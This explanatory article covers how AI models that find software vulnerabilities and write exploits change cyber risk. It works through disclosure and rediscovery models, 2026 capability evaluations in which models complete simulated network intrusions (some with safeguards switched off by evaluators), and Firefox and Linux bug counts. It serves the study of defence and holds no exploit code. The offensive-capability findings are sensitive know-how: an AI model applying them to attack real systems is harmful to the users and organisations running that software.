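# How AI that finds software vulnerabilities and writes exploits changes cyber risk in the short and long run

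## From a flaw in code to an attack, and what AI models changed in 2026

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its designers did not intend, such as crash on command or run a stranger's instructions. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to do this. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to take skilled people weeks. During 2026, AI models became able to find many flaws and write many exploits with little human help, both for people who repair software and for those who break into it. Whether releasing such a model raises or lowers the risk to computer users depends on the chain of events between the mistake and the harm, and the answer may differ between the first months after a release and the years that follow.

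### The life of a flaw

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls. In the late 1990s, a programmer made a mistake in its code that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The mistake reached users when the project released that code. The number of new flaws that reach users this way in a given period, through new or changed software, is called the introduction rate. For about 27 years, the mistake was a latent flaw, which is a vulnerability in software in use that the defender (anyone who makes, maintains or protects the software) has not found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company then found the flaw with its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview.

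Many people other than a program's makers could find a flaw in it first. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) examined about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Individual researchers, many of whom earn rewards called bug bounties, had found 53% of them, other organisations and projects 17%, and the makers' own staff 4%. For the rest, no source named a finder. The 4% is probably too low, because Mosk counted a flaw as found by the makers' staff only when there was explicit evidence.

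Attackers also search for flaws. Each side's discovery rate is the number of flaws it finds in a given period, and the overlap is the share of the flaws attackers find that defenders also find. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about and for which the software's maker has no fix available. Anthropic and others also use the term for any flaw the maker doesn't know about, whether or not an attacker does. Mosk cites an estimate that a zero-day stays open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects an attack that uses it.

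Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw to the project's maintainers, who fixed it. This followed the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the flaw after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. The private period keeps attackers from learning of the flaw while users have no defence, and the deadline pushes the maker to act on the report. Once the maker or another authorised issuer accepts the report, it reserves an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list and publishes the entry later, usually with the fix. Many makers release fixes and entries on a fixed schedule, monthly at Microsoft and quarterly at Oracle. If a maker does not respond, the finder can get an identifier from an independent issuer and publish without the maker's involvement. Mosk describes tighter rules in China, where makers must report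 flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists.

Patch development is the writing of a fix after a flaw is reported. A software maker's backlog consists of the flaws it has confirmed but not yet fixed. Patch deployment is the installation of the fix on the systems that need it. This is mostly done by people other than the maker, and some of them never do it. Chauvin notes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that many internet-connected devices and industrial systems rarely get updates, and that some older ones cannot take them at all.

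Once the flaw is public, it is called an n-day. An n-day usually has a patch, but each system remains vulnerable until the patch is installed. The patch also reveals the flaw, because a skilled reader can work out what was wrong from what changed. Unpatched systems are therefore in more danger after the patch is released than before. The exposure window is the time during which a working exploit exists and a system is still unpatched.

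Most published flaws are never used in an attack, as far as public records show. When attackers do use one, it may be added to a public catalogue as a known exploited vulnerability (KEV). Chauvin counts about 48,000 flaws published in 2025, of which makers or issuers rated around 4,000 critical. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 to its KEV catalogue that year. Mosk, who combines CISA's catalogue with a larger commercial one, finds public evidence of exploitation within two or three months for about 1% of flaws. Both counts miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Chauvin attributes the gap between 4,000 and 240 to attackers lacking the time to exploit the rest. If that is right, faster exploit writing could close much of the gap.

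### Two abilities that come apart

Finding a flaw lets a defender fix it or an attacker keep it secret for later use. An attacker then needs an exploit, while a defender mostly wants one as proof. Maintainers receive many reports of flaws that are harmless or don't exist, and a working exploit shows that a flaw is real and how much damage it allows. Chauvin regards this as the only defensive use of exploit writing and thinks the ability otherwise favours attackers. This use is fairly important, though, because the more flaws AI models report, the more time maintainers must spend sorting the real ones from the rest.

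A model can improve at one of these abilities and lag at the other. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind its Mythos 5 model at exploiting them.

Breaking into a live network is a separate task. An intruder has to move from machine to machine unnoticed, often using stolen passwords or careless settings rather than a new flaw. It matters here only because attackers can use exploits to do it. But several of the best-known tests of AI models are simulated break-ins, so their scores are weaker evidence of skill at finding software flaws than the headlines suggest.

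### What evaluators measured in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. In one of its standard tests, the capture-the-flag exercise, a model must exploit weaknesses in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

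Models were still weak at writing exploits. Chauvin says that at the start of 2026 they basically did not succeed on real targets. Nonetheless, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) noted that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools to assist their operations.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This is an example of staged access, in which vetted users get a model earlier or with fewer restrictions than everyone else. The aim is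 to give defenders a head start, a period in which they can use a model that attackers cannot.

AISI tested Mythos Preview that month, and the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI stressed that the network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

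ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures exploit writing on its own. It gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far the model's exploits get. The top result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable model that Anthropic then sold to the public. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21.4. That July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it at 32%. The gap was wider in arbitrary code execution than in the overall scores, because the most capable models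 achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead. Evidence of a similar advance in finding flaws was much weaker, because no benchmark of that ability was hard enough to separate the best models. At 21 large organisations, the number of published flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them as widely. In curl, a heavily audited code library that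 other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage at this task was probably fewer false alarms and more accurate judgements of severity. This reading is plausible, and it implies that attackers did not have to wait for Mythos Preview to start looking for flaws.

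In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark's 41 flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 newer ones. Astra achieved code execution on these far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of the company's models at that level. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into exploits without anyone directing it along the way.

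The security firm Irregular also tested the model and was more guarded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% success on the firm's vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. OpenAI's experts, by contrast, watched Astra break through a hardened browser and, separately, gain full control of a hardened operating system. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened".

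The newest result supports the stronger view. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

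| Simulated network | Model | Published (2026) | Full solves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | May | 3 of 10 | AISI |
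| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 | Constantin |

AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for these runs, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two products, both from November, are the same underlying model. Fable has the safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Developers can't restrict open-weight models in this way, because anyone can download and modify them, and their capabilities are close behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from the autumn did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new test networks.

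### Short run, long run and risk

The short run is the months when people are using new models to find old flaws and the patches are still spreading. The long run begins once they have worked through those old flaws, and after that most flaws that matter come from new software. The timing differs by system. A browser that updates itself may reach the long run quickly, while a factory controller that nobody can patch may stay in the short run until someone scraps it. Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be bumpy because patches roll out slowly, and expects defenders to have the advantage in finding flaws after that.

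Risk means expected harm. For a given period it can be written as

$$R = \sum_i n_i h_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of successful attacks one expects through flaw $i$ and $h_i$ is the average harm that each of them does. A count of flaws contains neither quantity. Suppose defenders find a thousand old flaws and every user installs the patches before an attacker writes an exploit. The published count goes up by a thousand, and risk falls by whatever attackers would have done with those flaws had they found them first. Now suppose that nobody finds anything new, but exploits for last year's flaws become cheap to write. The count stays where it was, and $n_i$ rises for every flaw that someone has left unpatched.

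## Whether defenders find the same flaws as attackers

Publishing a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so it can either raise or lower the expected number of attacks. The patch shortens the time users have no defence if an attacker was going to find the flaw anyway, but it creates a risk where there was none if no attacker would ever have found it. A defender's discovery therefore lowers risk only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. When people did most of the searching by hand, there were good reasons to think this was rarely the case.

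### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) turns this doubt into a comparison of costs. Someone has just found a flaw in widely used software and must decide whether to tell its maker. Let $C_{pub}$ be the cost of the attacks that follow once a flaw is public, and $C_{priv}$ the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about it. Telling the maker leads to $C_{pub}$, because attackers learn of the flaw and many users patch late. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker also finds the flaw, which happens with probability $p_r$. The attacker then uses it in secret until someone notices and the maker publishes a fix, so the total cost is $C_{priv} + C_{pub}$. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

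$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{C_{priv}}{C_{pub}} > \frac{1-p_r}{p_r}.$$

If attackers would rediscover one flaw in ten, finding and disclosing flaws reduces total damage only if secret attacks do more than nine times as much damage as public ones. Rescorla thought they usually do less. He cites an estimate that a secret flaw leaks after about a month on average, whereas many machines stay unpatched for months after a fix comes out.

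He had no direct measurement of $p_r$, so he inferred it from how fast people were using up the supply of flaws. In records of 1,391 flaws, and in four operating systems examined separately, he found no reliable sign that discoveries became rarer as software aged. If the supply is that large, two people searching at random will seldom find the same flaw. His estimate most favorable to disclosure was that people find half of a program's flaws in about 2.5 years (another passage of the paper gives 3.5). Even that was not enough to justify disclosure, because it is better for harm to come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cause at least 12% more harm than discovery by a defender for disclosure to be worthwhile.

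Rescorla chose most of his assumptions to favour disclosure. For instance, he treated everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker. But he acknowledged that his assumption of random search works against it, because if people tend to find flaws in the same order, others are likely to find a flaw soon after the first person does. Thor Lancelot Simon raised this objection on a mailing list in June 2004, saying that in his experience other people were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

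He also limited his conclusion to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. He noted two exceptions that matter much more now than they did then: research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile, and wider use of automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive by lowering $C_{pub}$.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) was the first reply with data. It looked at flaws that Microsoft's security bulletins credited to several people and checked which of those people had worked independently. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) did something similar with the bug trackers of larger projects, counting only serious flaws that two different parties had reported. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used rarer data, a set of more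 than 200 exploits spanning 14 years from a private group that kept many of them secret.

| Source | Flaws examined | Share found again | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | 7.7% | Until the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | 10.8% | Until the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | 21.9% | Until the patch |
| Ablon and Bogart | Over 200 with private exploits | 0.9% | 90 days |
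| Ablon and Bogart | The same | 5.8% | One year |
| Ablon and Bogart | The same | 40% | 14 years |

Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports another pair of figures often cited with these. Katie Moussouris, then at the bug-bounty company HackerOne, put the overlap between attackers' and defenders' finds at 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. The figures came from a simulation, and as of 2017, according to Herr and colleagues, no published paper had described its method or data, so they deserve little weight as measurements. Moussouris's conclusion from the simulation has held up better. She argued that giving defenders better search tools would shrink attackers' stockpiles of secret flaws much faster than paying bounties would, especially in mature software.

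The studies' results differ partly because they compared different people. Ozment and Herr's group each counted how often people who all reported to the maker found the same flaw. These people often look at the same products with similar tools. Herr's group also counted matches between outsiders and Google's own automated testing. Both counts end when the patch comes out, so they exclude anyone who would have found the flaw later. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

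Ablon and Bogart compared the flaws known to a group that wrote exploits with those known to the public, which is closer to the contest between attackers and defenders. They suggest that the overlap was low because the two sides wanted different flaws and searched for them differently. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often secret flaws become public, which isn't quite what critics of government stockpiles worry about. It is nearly the right measure of whether defenders find the same flaws as attackers, but Rescorla's $p_r$ measures the reverse, the chance that an attacker finds what a defender has found. The two are equal only if both sides find equally many flaws.

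If 5.8% of flaws are rediscovered, disclosure reduces harm only if secret attacks do about 16 times as much damage as public ones. The factor falls to 3.6 at a rediscovery rate of 21.9% and to 1.5 at 40%. Ozment was right that rediscovery was too common to ignore, but at the lower rates Rescorla's argument against disclosure still holds where users patch slowly.

### What happens when both sides search harder

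These rates describe how much searching people could afford at the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how the number of zero-days changes when both sides do more of it. In their model, software contains $N$ flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw until none remain, so an attacker with effort $A$ finds $\min(N,A)$ of them and a defender with effort $D$ finds $\min(N,D)$. "The defender" here means everyone with an interest in fixing the software. If the two search independently, the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is $(N-\min(N,D))/N$. Multiplying the attacker's finds by this chance gives the expected number of zero-days:

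$$E[S] = \min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}.$$

Suppose there are $N = 100$ flaws and both sides put in equal effort. At effort 10, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender misses 90% of those, which leaves 9 zero-days. At effort 50, the attacker finds 50 and the defender misses half of them, which leaves 25. At effort 90, the attacker finds 90 and the defender misses 10% of them, which leaves 9 again. At effort 100, none are left. Better tools for both sides therefore help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and help defenders after that.

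In the model, each additional flaw the defender finds removes $A/N$ expected zero-days, because $A/N$ is the chance that the attacker has found it too. At effort 10, nine in ten of the defender's finds are flaws the attacker would have missed, much as Rescorla feared, but at effort 90 that falls to one in ten. The value of finding flaws therefore depends on how thoroughly attackers search, and a tool that makes them more thorough also makes the defender's work more useful.

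The peak number of zero-days changes when attacker and defender put in unequal effort. If the defender always puts in twice the attacker's effort, zero-days peak at 12.5 and fall to zero once the attacker's effort reaches 50. If the defender always puts in half the attacker's effort, zero-days rise to 50 before they begin to fall.

Attackers often need only one way in, so the average can mislead. If the defender has found $D$ of the $N$ flaws, an attacker must find $N/(N-D)$ flaws on average to get one zero-day. With 100 flaws, that is about 1.1 when the defender has found 10, 2 when the defender has found 50, and 10 when the defender has found 90. By this measure, defenders' searching adds to the attacker's work from the start, but only slowly until they have found most of the flaws.

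The model assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it, so it leaves out $C_{pub}$. It can show whether attackers run out of zero-days, but not how much damage they do with n-days in the meantime.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula rests on three simplifying assumptions: each side finds flaws independently of the other, no new flaws arrive, and returns to effort stay constant until the flaws run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't remove the basic pattern. Such changes do move the turning point and change the number of zero-days, sometimes by a lot.

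The number of zero-days depends most on how much the attacker's findings overlap with the defender's. At effort 50, each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws. If they search independently, the attacker finds 25 flaws that the defender missed, and these are the zero-days. If both sides find the same 50, there are no zero-days. If the attacker finds only flaws the defender missed, there are 50.

Even without shared tools, attackers and defenders find more of the same flaws than chance would predict, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 flaws are easy and each side finds 80% of them, while the other 50 are hard and each side finds 20%. Each side still finds 50 flaws, but the expected number of zero-days is now $50(0.8)(0.2) + 50(0.2)(0.8) = 16$ instead of 25, because both sides find most of the easy ones.

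If developers keep adding flaws, $N$ keeps changing. Defenders can then get to the right-hand end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than new ones reach users. Garfinkel and Dafoe are optimistic about the long run only on this condition.

Constant returns are also unrealistic, since a searcher who has found most of the flaws keeps running into old ones. If each unit of effort hits a flaw at random, including flaws the same searcher already has, then effort $x$ finds $N(1-e^{-x/N})$ of them. The peak is still 25 zero-days, but it comes at effort 69 instead of 50, and getting back down to 9 takes effort 230 instead of 90. Diminishing returns thus delay the period in which defenders gain and increase the effort needed to reach it. If AI models make search cheap enough, that extra effort may not be much of an obstacle.

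### Shared tools and the overlap

The first reason Ozment listed for why two people might find the same flaw was that they use similar tools. In 2026 many people began running the same few AI models on the same code, and maintainers noticed the effect within months.

Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works with the Linux kernel's security list. By April 2026 the list was getting 5 to 10 reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Duplicates were arriving daily, which Tarreau says "never happened before". If that means at least one a day, duplicates make up at least a tenth of all reports. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that in May Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication". It also cites new kernel documentation, which says that several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. In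 *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), who maintains curl, likewise attributes its duplicates to more than one person running the same tools.

The Linux kernel's documentation now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. The rule is partly a way to cope with the volume of reports. It also makes sense for security if an attacker with the same tools has probably found the bug already, because keeping it secret then protects very little.

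Duplicate reports show overlap only among people who report flaws. A better test of the effect of sharing a model is to run the same model twice on the same code and compare the results. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) did this for several models. Of all the flaws found across the two runs, 35% to 83% were found by both, depending on the model. If both runs found the same number of flaws, each found 52% to 91% of the flaws that the other did.

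That is far above the 5.8% a year that Ablon and Bogart measured, but the comparison favors AI because the two runs covered the same code with the same setup, while the private group and the public could look at different programs and different parts of them. For code that both sides scan with the same model, Rescorla's inequality gives a very different result. At 91%, disclosure is worthwhile if secret attacks do at least about a tenth as much damage as public ones, and at 52% they must do about nine-tenths as much.

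In two studies, different AI models found and missed some of the same flaws. *QuiLL* (2025) tested older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, on known flaws and found that they mostly detected and missed the same ones. Old flaws may appear in the models' training data, which would make the models look more alike than they are. *HoF-Bench* (2026) used newer flaws that AI systems had found in real software, and gave ten cheap models the files that contained them. With some added context, every model found 21 of the flaws and no model found 11. Of the 21, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, two languages common on websites, and 9 of the 11 were in C, the language of much low-level system software. This is direct evidence for the split between easy and hard flaws in the example above. Among the remaining flaws, the models only partly overlapped in which ones they missed, so spreading a fixed number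 of scans across different models found more flaws than repeating scans with one model.

A model has much less work to do when it is given the right file. The security firm AISLE found that cheaper models could identify the same bugs as Mythos, a result reviewed in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. The code-scanning company Semgrep later ran a harder test, reported in *Needles and haystacks* (2026), and found that five other models missed two of the flaws Anthropic had credited to Mythos Preview unless the hints were extremely revealing. The most likely explanation is that recognising a flaw takes much less ability than locating it in a large program. If so, a defender with a stronger model than the attacker's will probably find most of the flaws the attacker can, while a defender with a weaker model will miss those that only the stronger one can locate.

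Attackers can also reduce the overlap on purpose. Before AI models, the main automated method was fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. Two people who fuzz the same part of a program in the same way find much the same flaws. But Chauvin notes that attackers concentrate on parts they know nobody fuzzes, which they can sometimes learn from public reports. They could do the same with AI by choosing programs that defenders have not scanned. Closed code may also reduce the overlap, because its maker can search the source while outsiders usually have only the finished program. It also means fewer outside volunteers can help the defender.

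The same model can find different flaws depending on how people organise the search. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic set 45 agents to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could share tools and decide among themselves where to look. They found many flaws that independently assigned agents had missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little. A defender who runs a simple scan therefore can't assume that it covers what a well-organised attacker would find with the same model.

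### From sparse to dense search

Chauvin describes the search for vulnerabilities before AI as sparse sampling. Skilled labour was scarce, so attackers and defenders each examined a small part of an enormous body of code and rarely looked in the same place. This low overlap favoured attackers. Fuzzing did not change this much, because setting it up for each program takes skilled work, and many important programs remain poorly covered. An AI model needs much less preparation. Chauvin argues that defenders can therefore search most of the code that matters for the first time, and that in the limit attackers have no zero-days left.

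In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, this is a move from the left end of the curve to the right. Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed. If attackers and defenders each independently found 75% of the flaws, the example with 100 flaws would leave about 19 zero-days. That is down from the peak of 25 but still twice as many as at effort 10. With equal and independent searches, coverage must exceed 90% before attackers have fewer zero-days than at effort 10. The number falls sooner if shared tools lead both sides to the same flaws, or if defenders put in more effort or have better models.

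Coverage also varies from program to program. Defenders have pointed the best models at browsers, operating systems and popular open-source libraries, but much obscure software has not been checked this way. Suppose two programs each have 100 flaws, and an attacker can find 50 in either. If defenders have independently found 90 of the flaws in the first program and 10 in the second, the attacker will have, on average, 5 zero-days in the first and 45 in the second. An attacker who can achieve its goal through either program will pick the second.

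## Whether the supply of findable flaws runs out

Defenders can find most of the flaws in a program only if the number it contains, or at least the number anyone can find, is limited. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed such a limit in their model. Lohn and Jackson (2022) did not assume one in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, and concluded that some improvements in finding flaws could leave defenders worse off. Repeated scans of Firefox and curl with AI models during 2026 provide some evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth.

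### How quickly finds dry up

In Lohn and Jackson's model, the number of new flaws a searcher finds per week is

$$R = C\,t^{-\alpha}$$

where $t$ is the number of weeks since the search began, $C$ is the starting rate, and $\alpha$ is how fast the finds dry up. If $\alpha$ is 0, the hundredth week is as productive as the first. If it is 1, the hundredth week is a hundredth as productive, and if it is 2, a ten-thousandth. A large $C$ can mean that the program is full of flaws or that the searcher is good. A large $\alpha$ means that some flaws are much easier to find than others, or that the searcher can find only a few kinds and soon has them all.

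The total found between weeks $T_1$ and $T_2$ is the integral of this rate:

$$S = \frac{C}{1-\alpha}\left(T_2^{\,1-\alpha} - T_1^{\,1-\alpha}\right).$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1, the exponent $1-\alpha$ is negative, so the term with $T_2$ shrinks towards zero as the search goes on. The total from week 1 onwards then never exceeds $C/(\alpha-1)$, and the search saturates. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the exponent is positive and the total grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

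Lohn and Jackson took their values of $\alpha$ from earlier studies. For simple fuzzers, it was between 2 and 4, depending on the software. For bug-bounty participants as a group, it was about 0.4. One of the fuzzers had run on FFmpeg for 18 days and caused 400 different crashes, which correspond to about 36 distinct bugs. From this they estimated $C$ at about 85.5. With $\alpha$ at 3, that fuzzer would find at most 43 bugs if it ran forever, so it had already found most of them in those 18 days.

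Bounty hunters start much more slowly. Leaving out the initial rush when a programme opens, Lohn and Jackson put $C$ at about 6. Between weeks 1 and 52, the hunters find

$$S = \frac{6}{0.6}\left(52^{0.6} - 1\right) \approx 97.$$

To represent an AI system that is better at finding difficult flaws, Lohn and Jackson kept $C$ at 6 and divided $\alpha$ by ten. The total becomes

$$S = \frac{6}{0.96}\left(52^{0.96} - 1\right) \approx 271.$$

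Both searchers start at the same rate, but by week 52 the bounty hunters find about 1.2 flaws a week and the AI system 5.1.

They also considered an AI system that has the bounty hunters' $\alpha$ but works ten times as fast. It finds only about four times as many flaws ($10^{0.6}$), or about 386 over the same period, because it also reaches the difficult ones sooner. The more creative system overtakes it in weekly finds after about 46 weeks, and in total finds after almost three years.

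### Why creative search might hurt defenders

Lohn and Jackson concluded that faster search helps defenders, while more creative search may not. A fast search with a high $\alpha$ soon finds everything it can, perhaps before the software is released, and leaves little for an attacker with a similar tool. A creative search never runs out of new flaws, which defenders must fix and attackers can use. The summary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where both worked, recommends that discovery tools "aim to increase speed of discovery but not creativity".

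This conclusion depends on treating the supply of flaws as unlimited. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that it can't be, but think the limit might be many years away because human searchers had shown no sign of reaching it. They also treat each flaw found as a burden on defenders. That is reasonable if the supply is unlimited, because fixing 271 flaws would leave attackers with as many as before, and defenders would get only the work of fixing them and the danger that comes with each published patch.

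If the supply is finite, each fix leaves attackers with less to find. Suppose that attackers and defenders have the same tool, search independently and find equally many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula then gives the expected number of zero-days for the bounty hunters' total of 97 and the creative system's 271:

| Flaws in the program | Zero-days if each side finds 97 | Zero-days if each side finds 271 |
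|---|---|---|
| 300 | 66 | 26 |
| 368 | 71 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 198 |
| 3,000 | 94 | 247 |
| Unlimited | 97 | 271 |

The creative tool leaves attackers with fewer zero-days if the program has fewer than 368 flaws (97 plus 271), and with more if it has more than that. Lohn and Jackson's advice therefore reverses when the supply is small enough for the creative tool to find most of it. In a program with 300 flaws, a fuzzer that can find only 43 leaves 257 behind, however fast it runs. A faster fuzzer helps defenders find the easy flaws sooner, but they need a more creative tool to find the rest. The power law can't hold exactly in such a program, since finds must slow down as the supply shrinks. Defenders would therefore need more than a year to find 271 flaws, but they would have the same advantage once they did.

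In this model, $\alpha$ measures how long a tool keeps finding flaws, whether or not they are novel. A tool that keeps finding ordinary mistakes throughout a program for years has a low $\alpha$ and would count as creative. In the usual sense of the word, the AI models of 2026 look at first to be fast rather than creative. Several companies in Project Glasswing told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports Mozilla's view that an elite human researcher could have found every one of those flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says that AI tools find new instances of familiar mistakes, and that he has not seen one report a new kind.

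### Firefox after April

Mozilla's monthly counts of security bugs fixed in Firefox, which Willison reproduces, ranged from 17 to 31 in 2025. They rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the two AI searches behind much of this rise. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mythos Preview then found the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them high-severity.

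The first search did not exhaust the supply. It is less clear how much of the increase came from the better model, because by April Mozilla had also extended its fuzzing infrastructure with an automated system that ran many searches in parallel and removed duplicates. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits other AI models with some of the finds.

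Counts for later releases are harder to compare because Mozilla had changed how it counted. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reports a list of 76 flaws in late September, almost half of them critical. *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (TecStudio, 2026) gives 167 security fixes for the October release. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the official advisory for Firefox 150 had only 41 entries because Mozilla had grouped many bugs under a few identifiers. SecurityWeek took the short list as a sign that many of the 271 bugs were minor, which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's rating of 180 as high severity.

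Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), which makes the newer lists longer. It has also released new versions more often since September, so each list is shorter than it would otherwise be. One can safely say only that October's count of 167 is well below April's 423 and several times a normal month's count in 2025.

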